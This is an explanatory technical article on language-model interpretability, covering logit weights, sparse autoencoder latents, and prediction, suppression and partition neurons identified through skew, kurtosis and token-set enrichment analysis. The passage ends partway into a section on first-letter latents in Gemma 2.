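# Latents that promote or suppress next tokens in the late layers of language models

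## What does a latent near the output do to the next token?

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token, or piece of text, is. It does this through dozens of layers of arithmetic on long vectors of numbers, and few of the individual numbers have a meaning that a person could name. Interpretability researchers therefore train sparse dictionaries, which are sets of many thousands of directions chosen so that adding up a few of them can approximate any vector the model produces. Each direction belongs to a unit called a latent (many papers say "feature"), which is active on some texts and inactive on others. Some latents track what the text so far is about. Many latents near the end of the model affect the next token more directly. When active, they raise or lower the scores of a particular set of tokens, such as the various spellings of "hair".

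### From text to probabilities

The model first splits its input into tokens, such as words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its largest version represents each one as a vector of 1,600 numbers. A stack of layers then updates that vector. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard design. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time and whose units are the model's neurons. Both blocks add their output to the running vector, called the residual stream, instead of replacing it.

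After the last layer, then, the residual stream at a position is a plain sum: the vector of the original token plus everything that every block has added since. The final normalisation brings this sum to a standard scale. In its older form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; the newer RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then multiply each entry by a learned constant. Next comes the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of a token's row with the normalised vector is that token's score, its logit:

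$$\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(x)$$

The softmax turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u}}$$

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of this fraction by $e^5$, so the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Only differences between logits count. Raising one token's logit by 1 relative to another's multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e$, about 2.72, whatever the rest of the vocabulary does. (Google's Gemma 2 models, which much of this research uses, put a smooth cap on the logits just before the softmax. For those models, the calculations below describe the scores before the cap.)

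### Sparse dictionaries

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model neuron by neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more distinct properties than it has dimensions by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

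A sparse dictionary is an attempt to recover those directions. The most common kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to reproduce it by way of a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of which are zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ produces the zeros. In a ReLU dictionary it replaces negative numbers with zero, and in a TopK dictionary it keeps the $K$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$ while few entries of $z$ are active. ReLU dictionaries keep the number of active entries low with a penalty on the size of $z$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

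Written out latent by latent, the second equation becomes

$$x \approx b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$, the decoder vector of latent $i$, is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The matching row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is its encoder vector. The encoder vector determines when the latent fires and how strongly, and the decoder vector is what the latent contributes when it does. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that these are separate operations, and they measured how far the two vectors diverge. In dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B the average cosine similarity between them is about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and it drops to about 0.55 in early layers. In Llama-3.1-8B it is well below the Gemma values throughout. Knowing what switches a latent on therefore does not settle what it does to the output.

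The autoencoder is trained only to reconstruct activations, not to predict the next token. Bricken and colleagues point out that a latent's effect on the output can therefore serve as a check. For example, if a latent that fires on Arabic text also raises the scores of Arabic tokens, the training objective did not guarantee that agreement.

Researchers train dictionaries mainly on the residual stream, MLP outputs, and attention block outputs. A residual stream dictionary breaks down everything the model has accumulated up to that depth, while the other two break down only what one block adds. All three have decoder vectors with as many entries as the residual stream, so one can multiply these vectors directly by the unembedding. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs on the neurons inside the MLP instead, so they first had to pass each decoder vector through the MLP's output matrix.

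### Logit weights

Suppose a latent in the last layer is active at value $z$. It adds $z\,d$ to the residual stream. Call everything else in the stream $r$, so that the final vector is $r + z\,d$. For a model with RMSNorm, the normalisation divides this by a single number $s$, the root mean square of the whole vector, and multiplies the entries by learned constants. Those constants never change after training, so one can fold them into $W_U$ once and for all. What remains is

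$$\ell = \frac{1}{s}\,W_U\,r \;+\; \frac{z}{s}\,W_U\,d$$

The second term, the latent's contribution, is $z$ times $W_U d$, scaled by a factor $1/s$ that is the same for every token. The vector $W_U d$ contains the latent's logit weights, one number per vocabulary token, computed from the weights of the model and the dictionary without running the model on any text. The text determines how strongly the latent fires, but not which tokens gain and which lose.

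The derivation is approximate because it treats the scale $s$ as a constant. In fact, $s$ depends on the whole vector, including the latent's own part, so changing $z$ also changes $s$ slightly. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) also fixes the normalisation factor, using its value from the unaltered run, which makes the effect of each part on the logits exactly linear. LayerNorm's subtraction of the average is already linear, so it needs no approximation. Liu and Deng instead apply the final normalisation to the decoder vector by itself. With RMSNorm, this multiplies the logit weights by a positive constant, so the order of the tokens stays the same, but the weights no longer give the size of the latent's effect on the logits in an actual text.

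Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the next-token probabilities, so researchers have to choose a zero point for logit weights. Bricken and colleagues set the median weight to zero. McGrath and colleagues, who work with logits, subtract the mean. With either choice, a positive number means that the token gains relative to a typical token. In a histogram, the weights of the Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied form a large hump at zero and a much smaller one far to the right, which consists of Arabic characters and the byte fragments from which the model assembles them. Other latents have histograms with different shapes, and researchers can sort them with little computation using statistics such as skew and kurtosis.

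Reading internal vectors through the unembedding goes back to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who named the method the logit lens. It takes GPT-2's residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final steps to it as if no layers remained. In the earliest layers, the result was sometimes gibberish. Later layers gave tokens of roughly the right kind, then better guesses, which often approached the model's actual prediction well before the last layer. After the words "model with 175", for instance, intermediate layers favoured "million" and later ones a comma (the right answer was "billion"). Nostalgebraist's explanation was that each layer only adds to the stream, which tends to keep vectors at different depths in the same coordinates. Nostalgebraist also warned that the activations probably hold other information that no list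 of token scores can show.

Applying the logit lens to a single decoder vector, rather than to the whole residual stream, gives a latent's logit weights. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) do this in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* and take the twenty highest-scoring tokens as a description of the latent's role. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) instead fits a sparse dictionary to the rows of the unembedding matrix, so that a token's logit-lens score breaks down into contributions from directions that many tokens share.

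### A worked example

As an example, a model has a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1, 1, 2 and 0. A latent with logit weights 1, 0.9, 0 and 0 fires at a value of 2, and the scale $s$ is 1.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit weight | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 3 | 0.45 |
| dog | 1 | 0.20 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.37 |
| the | 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 2 | 0.16 |
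| full stop | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The latent doesn't change the logit of "the", but the probability of "the" falls from 0.53 to 0.16 because probabilities must add up to one and "cat" and "dog" now have a larger share. So a drop in a token's probability doesn't show that a latent suppresses that token in particular. The ratio of the probability of "the" to that of the full stop stays at about 7.4 to 1.

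If the latent instead lowers one token, with a weight of −1 on "the" and 0 elsewhere, and again fires at 2, the logits become 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the probabilities about 0.37, 0.37, 0.13 and 0.13. "Cat" again overtakes "the", but the full stop also gains, from 0.07 to 0.13, because the probability lost by "the" is shared among all the other tokens in proportion to what they already had.

The zero point matters here too. Weights of 0, −0.1, −1 and −1 would produce exactly the probabilities in the table, so with four tokens we could equally well say that the first latent promotes animals or that it suppresses everything else. The right description is usually clearer in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. If nearly all the weights are close together and a few dozen are much higher, it makes more sense to say that the latent promotes those few dozen tokens than that it suppresses all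 the others. The description is still ambiguous for latents that split the vocabulary into two large groups.

How much a latent changes a token's probability also depends on the other tokens' logits. Had "the" started with a logit of 10, the same latent at the same strength would have raised the probability of "cat" only from about 0.0001 to 0.0009. That is a sevenfold increase, but the model would still hardly ever write "cat". Bricken and colleagues list this as one of the ways logit weights can overstate a latent's importance, because the latent might fire only where other parts of the model have already made its tokens very unlikely. They checked for this by removing the latents they examined, and found that the effects were real.

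### Direct and total effect

So far we have considered only the latent's direct effect, which is the change in the logits when its contribution travels along the residual stream to the unembedding unchanged. But every layer after the latent also takes the residual stream as input. Some neurons in those layers will fire more or less, and their attention may shift to other words. The total effect includes these changes. To measure it, we change the latent's value, run the rest of the model, and compare the final logits with those of the unaltered run.

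*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes an altered intermediate state as passing through a function $F$, which stands for all the remaining layers, and then through the unembedding. At the final layer there is no $F$, and the state goes directly to the unembedding.

For small changes one can see how the two effects come together. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, approximates the total effect of adding $\alpha d$ to the stream as $\alpha J d$, where $J$ is the matrix of sensitivities of the logits to the residual stream at that point. Leave the normalisation aside and suppose one block remains, whose output responds to small changes in its input through a matrix $A$. Since the block adds its output to the stream,

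$$J\,d = W_U(I + A)\,d = W_U\,d + W_U A\,d$$

The first term is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through the block. With $n$ blocks left, there are $n$ factors of the form $(I + A)$, and multiplying them out gives $2^n$ terms, of which exactly one is the direct effect, $W_U d$. There are 1,024 terms with ten blocks left and only two with one block left, so a later latent has fewer indirect effects, though most of the terms may be tiny. The direct effect is also the only one that is the same in every text. Because $A$ depends on the text, a latent in the middle of the model can push the output one way in one sentence and another way in the next.

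Measurements support this, at least for whole layers. McGrath and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays professionally. They computed each layer's direct effect on the model's top token, then replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and recorded how much the token's logit changed. The two measures agreed poorly except in the late layers. The direct effect was usually larger, which was unexpected because replacing a layer's output should remove its direct effect and also disrupt later layers. It was larger because later layers changed their own output and made up for part of the loss. Much work has followed on this self-repair, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reviews it.

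Liu and Deng set one latent at a time to zero on the text that activates it most and measured the change in the logit of the token with the latent's highest logit weight. In Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers, the median change was 0.8 at layer 20 and 7.1 at layer 40. Latents of similar decoder length whose logit weights favoured no coherent set of tokens changed the corresponding logit by less than 0.05 at both layers. So the logit weights do identify tokens whose logits in the model's final output depend on the latent. The larger change at layer 40 is weaker evidence that direct and total effects converge with depth, because latents in later layers may simply have higher activations, and the experiment did not compare the predicted change with the observed one.

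Even in the last layer the match is not exact, and the culprit is the scale $s$. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They used Pythia models, in which the attention block and the MLP of a layer run side by side, so that only the final normalisation follows a head in the last layer. Replacing such a head's output ought to change the correct token's logit by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. It usually changed it by less. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scales before and after the replacement, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in direct effect, then

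$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

The output of a head that helps to predict a token tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. Removing the head therefore tends to shrink the stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains of every logit. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most. Even a small reduction can offset much of the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.5. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, rescaling the full logit adds 0.3 and removing the head's rescaled contribution subtracts 0.51. The net loss is 0.21, less than half the 0.5 predicted from the direct effect. The same algebra applies to a latent, and the error is worst for a weak latent that supports a token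 the model already scores highly.

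## What are prediction and suppression neurons?

Researchers computed logit weights for neurons before they computed them for latents. A neuron in an MLP has an input vector and an output vector $w_{\text{out}}$, which play the same roles as a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. Apart from a constant, the output of an MLP is a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = b + \sum_j a_j(x)\, w_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$$

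Here $a_j(x)$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $W_U w_{\text{out}}^{(j)}$ gives its logit weights.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (2022), Geva, Caciularu and colleagues made a general claim about logit weights like these. They claimed that a neuron's output vector is a small update that makes a sparse set of related tokens more likely, and that the model arrives at its prediction by adding up many such updates. Two years later, a survey of every neuron in several copies of GPT-2 found many that instead make a set of related tokens less likely.

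### Five copies of GPT-2

The terms "prediction neuron" and "suppression neuron" come from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies five GPT-2 medium models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Each model has 98,304 neurons, with 4,096 in each of its 24 layers.

They first looked for neurons that reappear across models. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and matched each neuron in the first model with the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others. As a baseline, they repeated the matching after randomly rotating each layer of neurons. Only 1,253 neurons in the first model had correlations that exceeded the baseline by more than 0.5 on average. Many of these fired on something easy to name, such as a particular word or a medical text. In the later layers, almost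 all of them also had one of three kinds of logit weights.

A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a coherent set of tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. One example raises whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which in ordinary text are mostly years. A suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of such a set instead. One lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis, and another lowers the same range of years that the first example raises. A partition neuron raises one part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest. The example here raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. In GPT-2's vocabulary, a leading space usually marks the start of a new word, so this neuron shifts the odds between starting a new word and continuing the current one.

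Gurnee and colleagues compare such neurons to motor neurons, because they are easier to understand by what they do than by what they represent.

To find out which tokens a neuron affects, researchers tested its logit weights against several hundred token properties, such as being all capitals or containing a digit. Each test measured how much of the variance in the logit weights is explained by whether a token has the property. This works well for partition neurons, but less well for prediction neurons with a small token set. Even a property that matches the set exactly explains little of the variance, because most of it comes from small differences among the thousands of other tokens. These neurons are easier to identify from the shape of the whole distribution of logit weights.

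### Skew and kurtosis

Suppose $X$ is the logit weight of a randomly chosen vocabulary token, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then

$$\mathrm{Skew}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3\right], \qquad \mathrm{Kurt}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{X-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Cubing keeps the sign, so the skew is positive when the extreme tokens are mostly on the high side and negative when they are mostly on the low side. The fourth power removes the sign and magnifies outliers, so the kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie very far from the rest in either direction. Excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian (bell curve). Gurnee and colleagues seem not to subtract the 3, since they give 3 as the value for a Gaussian.

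Here are some invented neurons with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whose logit weights otherwise follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| Logit weights | Variance | Skew | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve only | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 tokens at +10 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 7.7 |
| 50 tokens at −10 | 1.1 | −0.84 | 7.7 |
| 25 tokens at +10 and 25 at −10 | 1.1 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Half the tokens centred on +2, half on −2 | 5.0 | 0 | −1.3 |

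Prediction and suppression neurons both have high kurtosis, but prediction neurons have positive skew (second row) and suppression neurons have negative skew (third row). The partition neuron in the last row moves half the vocabulary each way, which produces no outliers, so it can be identified by its variance but not by its kurtosis.

The fourth row fits none of the three types. It has the kurtosis of a prediction neuron, but it raises one set of tokens and lowers another, so its skew is zero. The statistics also don't measure meaning. Fifty unrelated tokens at +10 would give the same numbers as fifty tokens that are all years, so someone still has to check whether the outliers are related.

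### Where the neurons are

Gurnee and colleagues then computed these statistics for every neuron in all five models. They used cosines instead of raw logit weights, dividing each weight by the length of the neuron's output vector and the length of the token's row in the unembedding. Dividing by the output vector's length doesn't affect skew or kurtosis, but dividing by the row's length keeps a token with an unusually long row from looking like an outlier for many neurons.

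Prediction neurons became increasingly common from about the middle of the model onwards. At the very end, the balance shifted suddenly towards a much larger number of suppression neurons. The pattern was very similar across the five models. Plots of percentiles by layer, and of the skew of high-kurtosis neurons in the last four layers, show this trend but don't give the number of each type per layer.

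GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into logits. A neuron that writes in the direction of "Paris" might therefore be changing the model's representation of a "Paris" already in the text, but would still appear to predict "Paris" next. To check whether this affected their results, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models, which use separate matrices and range from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same.

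They concluded that Geva and colleagues' claim should be limited to late MLP layers and should include suppression as well as promotion. They also suggested that the model first promotes candidate tokens, then uses suppression neurons to sharpen or calibrate the distribution. Oddly, suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one they suppress.

The evidence is stronger for the first conclusion, about where suppression neurons are, than for the second, that the model works in two steps. The study classified neurons by their weights alone, and it intervened only on other kinds of neurons, such as "entropy" neurons, which change the model's overall confidence. Logit weights give only a neuron's direct effect on the output, which is less of a problem in the last layers than just past the midpoint. Testing whether the model works in two steps would require measuring neuron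 activity during predictions.

### Gated neurons

Most newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream:

$$a(x) = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

The Swish function is close to zero for very negative inputs and leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged, so the first factor works roughly as a switch. The second factor can be positive or negative. GPT-2's neurons have activations that hardly go below zero, but a gated neuron can have a large activation of either sign, and when the activation is negative, the neuron subtracts its output vector. The same neuron can therefore promote "when" in one sentence and suppress it in another.

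This undermines skew as a way to tell prediction from suppression. Reversing the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ doesn't change the neuron's behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel, but it turns positive skew into negative. Which version training produces is arbitrary.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, dealt with this by multiplying the skew by the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$. An open gate usually comes with a positive activation if those vectors point the same way, and a negative one if they point in opposite directions. The product also stays the same when both signs are reversed. They call the result "not very trustworthy".

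With this rule they found 1,319 prediction neurons, 410 suppression neurons and 1,000 partition neurons among the 352,256 neurons of OLMo-7B. Most were in the final layers, as in GPT-2. The counts depend on the cutoffs Gerstner and Schütze chose, so they don't estimate how common each type is. They decided in advance to class the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons, then set the kurtosis cutoff high enough that no neuron fell into two classes, which gave an excess kurtosis of 231. The fifty tokens in the invented example would have to be about thirty standard deviations from the mean, instead of ten, to reach that cutoff. A lower one would have produced many more prediction and suppression neurons.

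The split between prediction and suppression is even less reliable. Gerstner and Schütze examined six of these neurons closely, using the texts that activated them most in 20 million tokens of training data. For four of the six, the label matches what the neuron does at its strongest activation. One of these four has an output vector that points away from "when". On skew alone it would be a suppression neuron, but its strongest activations are negative, so it promotes "when", and the rule correctly labels it a prediction neuron.

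The rule misclassifies the other two neurons. One raises "there" after phrases such as "here or", with an activation of 14.4, and its strongest activation in the other direction is only −2.3. In practice it is clearly a prediction neuron, but the rule classifies it as a suppression neuron because the cosine between its gate and input vectors is −0.03, so close to zero that the sign is almost random. The other, which the rule classifies as a prediction neuron, fires most strongly where it lowers "again", often when the actual next word is "meanwhile" or "instead". It also sometimes promotes "again" weakly, for instance after "once". In most of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the typical neuron's gate and input vectors are nearly at right angles, so the first kind of error is probably common and the OLMo counts can't confirm that suppression comes after prediction.

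The study mainly examined how the directions a neuron reads relate to the direction it writes. For 826 of the 1,319 prediction neurons, the output vector has an absolute cosine similarity below 0.5 with both the gate vector and the input vector. These vectors have to be examined separately, as do the encoder and decoder vectors of a latent.

### Models that reuse their layers

In GPT-2, the last layers run after most of the others and are also closest to the unembedding. Looped models partly separate these two properties because they run the same stack of layers several times. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) measured the share of prediction and suppression neurons in each layer of several looped models.

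Most of the models Blayney and colleagues examined have a few final layers that run only once, after the last loop, and the prediction and suppression neurons tend to be there. Ouro, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, has no such layers. All 24 of its layers are in the loop, which runs four times, so these neurons act at the end of the first pass as well as the last. Blayney and colleagues connect this to how accuracy changes across layers when they use the logit lens to read answers to multiple-choice questions from Ouro's residual stream. In the later loops, accuracy falls in the early layers and then recovers. The early layers seem to convert the stream from a next-token prediction back into a form the rest of the loop can use.

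This suggests that such neurons form where the model has to output a prediction, not after a particular amount of computation. Ouro's training may be part of the reason, since it adds up the prediction errors from the loops instead of using only the last loop's error.

### One neuron, several token sets

Unlike the neurons described so far, many neurons have several sets of tokens, which a single list of top tokens describes poorly. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the observation that neurons with one clear concept tend to have high kurtosis. They compared neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that other researchers had already linked to single concepts with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama and 95% in OLMo. They also followed a version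 of OLMo through training. Median kurtosis began near zero and rose sharply early on, most of all in the middle and final layers, so the model learns this property during training.

Mixing hides this signal. If an output vector is a sum of several directions, $w_{\text{out}} = v_1 + \dots + v_k$, then its logit weights are a sum too:

$$W_U w_{\text{out}} = W_U v_1 + \dots + W_U v_k$$

Each direction may have a few extreme tokens of its own, but its small effects on all the other tokens add to the background. If $k$ directions are independent and equally large, and each has excess kurtosis $\kappa$, their sum has excess kurtosis $\kappa/k$. Ten directions with an excess kurtosis of 50 would produce a neuron with an excess kurtosis of 5, which looks unremarkable. Skew shrinks too, and it can cancel out entirely if some directions raise their tokens while others lower theirs.

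Avrahamy and colleagues try to reverse the mixing with a method called ROTATE, which needs only the model's weights. It searches for a vector $v$ of the same length as the neuron's vector $w$ that minimises

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(W_U v)\big) + 1 - \cos(w, v)$$

The first term rewards directions that affect a few tokens strongly, and the second keeps the search close to the original neuron. When the search settles on a direction, which they call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens responsible for its high kurtosis and searches again. Without the masking, it finds nearly the same channel every time. They ran a fixed 50 rounds for each vector, so the number of rounds doesn't mean that a neuron has 50 token sets.

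One of their examples is neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, a gated neuron. These are some of the channels in its output vector:

| Tokens in the channel | Skew | Sign of activation that promotes them |
|---|---|---|
| "negative", "positive" | +4.6 | Positive |
| Closing brackets in code | +8.7 | Positive |
| Dashes | +6.3 | Positive |
| "wasn't", "didn't" | −4.1 | Negative |
| "until" in several languages | −4.2 | Negative |
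| "wait", "waiting" | −4.2 | Negative |

The neuron fires positively on code with comparison operators and on text about plus and minus signs. It fires negatively on text such as "wasn't until 1817" in a sentence about a city. All the channels act at once, so each time the neuron fires, it promotes some of these sets and suppresses others. Calling it either a prediction neuron or a suppression neuron would leave out half of what it does.

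Avrahamy and colleagues removed one channel at a time from output vectors and had the model put the remaining vector into words. The removed channel's tokens became 87% to 90% rarer in the answers, while removing a different channel made them somewhat more common. This shows that the channels are fairly separate parts of the vector. But they enlarged the vector and inserted it at the model's input, which is very different from a neuron firing at layer 18 in ordinary text.

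Another of their checks gives more reason for caution. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, they looked up where each channel's top 50 tokens fall in the undivided vector's token ranking. The median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to that of randomly chosen tokens. They take this as a sign that the method finds tokens the ordinary list misses. But the logits depend on the whole output vector, and a token in the middle of its ranking gets almost no direct push relative to the others, whatever channel it belongs to. The check used gate vectors, which affect when a neuron fires but not which tokens it promotes. If output vectors give similar ranks, many of the weaker channels would reflect one way to split the vector and would be little help in identifying the tokens the neuron promotes.

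## What kinds of token-promoting and token-suppressing latents exist?

Sparse dictionaries are meant to separate what neurons mix together, so we might hope that their latents have cleaner token sets than neurons do. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (2024), an informal post, Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin measured the standard deviation, skew and kurtosis of latents' logit weights, following Gurnee and colleagues. They used a sparse autoencoder for the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 8 of 12, which they chose arbitrarily. About a third of the model's layers come after that point, and they can add to a latent's direct effect or undo it.

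### Classes of latents in GPT-2 small

Most of the distributions were rough bell curves with a few outliers. On latent 6649, for example, the highest tokens have to do with statistics, while the lowest have nothing obvious in common. Bloom and Lin found this to be typical: the top of the list often makes sense and the bottom usually doesn't. Other latents had quite different distributions, which they grouped roughly as follows:

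| Class | Statistics | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|
| Local context | High kurtosis, low standard deviation | Closing brackets, closing quotation marks |
| Prediction | High skew, standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.07 | Digits, words in capitals, one form of the verb |
| Partition | High standard deviation, positive skew, low kurtosis | Tokens with or without a leading space or a capital |
| Suppression | Negative skew, low kurtosis | Less clearly defined sets |

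Local context latents are also prediction latents as the term has been used so far, but their token sets are very small. Latent 5382, which promotes verbs ending in "-ing", and latent 89, which promotes tokens in capitals, have larger sets. Latent 4467 is a partition latent that promotes tokens without a leading space. This pattern is clear in a histogram of logit weights that shows tokens with and without a leading space in different colours, but it isn't obvious from the latent's top tokens or the texts that activate it.

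Suppression latents have low kurtosis, unlike Gurnee and colleagues' suppression neurons, which have high kurtosis because they strongly suppress a small set of tokens. Bloom and Lin weren't sure that a clear boundary separates suppression latents from partition latents.

The boundary between partition and suppression latents is blurry. By Bloom and Lin's count, 33,135 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens begin with a space. A latent that gave all of these tokens one logit weight and all other tokens a second, higher one would raise the smaller group and have a skew of +0.67. Swapping the two weights would raise the larger group and make the skew −0.67, and kurtosis would be low in both cases. On skew and kurtosis alone, the first would look like a partition latent and the second like a suppression latent, although both split the vocabulary into the same two groups.

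Bloom and Lin set no thresholds apart from the range in the table, and they didn't count what share of latents falls into each class. They also plotted skew and kurtosis for the other layers, but didn't examine the latents there. So the post shows that these kinds of latents exist in the middle of a small model, but not how common they are.

### Token set enrichment analysis

Skew and kurtosis can show that a latent singles out some tokens, but not which property the tokens share. To test for a particular property, Bloom and Lin adapted gene set enrichment analysis from biology. This method ranks genes, for instance by how strongly they correlate with a disease, and tests whether the genes in a known set cluster near one end of the ranking. Bloom and Lin used tokens instead of genes and ranked them by logit weight.

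The algorithm goes down the ranked list and keeps a running sum, which rises at each token in the set and falls at every other token. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* defines the enrichment score as the running sum's largest deviation from zero. In the simplest version, which the protein-data paper *SomaModules* describes as the classic one, all upward steps are the same size. If $m$ of the $N$ tokens are in the set, each step up is $1/m$ and each step down is $1/(N-m)$, so the sum always ends at zero.

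Here is an invented list of ten tokens. The set consists of the four that a careless program might label as "-ing" verbs, so each step up is 0.25 and each step down is about 0.17:

| Rank | Token | Logit weight | In the set? | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | running | 2.1 | Yes | 0.25 |
| 2 | taking | 1.9 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 3 | seen | 0.6 | No | 0.33 |
| 4 | making | 0.5 | Yes | **0.58** |
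| 5 | table | 0.2 | No | 0.42 |
| 6 | the | 0.0 | No | 0.25 |
| 7 | blue | −0.1 | No | 0.08 |
| 8 | Paris | −0.3 | No | −0.08 |
| 9 | 7 | −0.4 | No | −0.25 |
| 10 | String | −1.2 | Yes | 0.00 |

The score is 0.58, which the sum reaches at the fourth token. Scores range from 1, when all the set's tokens come first, to −1, when they all come last. If we remove "string", which isn't a verb, the set has three tokens, the steps become 1/3 and 1/7, and the score rises to 0.86.

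Something similar happened with latent 5382, which had the highest score in Bloom and Lin's tests. Some tokens labelled as "-ing" verbs were far down its list, but these were "Viking", "Ring" and "String", which NLTK, a common language-processing toolkit, had wrongly labelled. NLTK's part-of-speech tagger expects whole sentences, not single tokens.

A latent can also score well on one set of tokens only because that set overlaps with another. Latent 18006 scored highly for both past-tense verbs and past participles. The two forms are the same word for most English verbs, so a latent specific to one form would still score well on both. Pairs such as "began" and "begun" would show whether the latent is specific to one form, but Bloom and Lin didn't run that test.

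A token set can also be too narrow. Latent 2896 stood out when tested with the 300 most common boys' names, but its highest tokens included titles such as "Mr" and rarer male names, and its lowest were mostly related to women. It often fires on punctuation after "he" or "his". It is better described as promoting male terms and suppressing female ones than as promoting boys' names. Because its skew isn't negative, it couldn't have been identified as a suppressing latent from the statistics alone.

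The variance test that Gurnee and colleagues used on neurons works poorly for small token sets. Enrichment avoids this problem because its score depends on where the set's tokens rank, so 200 tokens at the very top score as well as 20,000 would. But the equal-step version gives those 200 tokens the same score whether they are far above the rest or barely above. Weighted versions correct for this by taking larger upward steps for tokens with larger logit weights.

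Scores for sets of different sizes aren't directly comparable, because smaller sets tend to score further from zero by chance. With equal steps and a randomly shuffled vocabulary, the score of a 216-token set (the size of the past-tense set) would typically deviate from zero by about 0.06, and that of the set of tokens with a leading space by less than 0.01. Some sets scored higher than others across many latents. Bloom and Lin doubted that size was the reason, but they didn't calculate what scores chance alone would produce. They also tested only the 5,000 latents with the highest skew, which leaves out those most likely to suppress tokens.

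### Latents for the next token's first letter

Logit weights are easier to trust at the very end of a model, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding remain. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found a family of latents there that affect tokens according to their first letter. They were studying dense latents, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens and which many researchers had suspected were accidents of training. They used sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma models, with about 16,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

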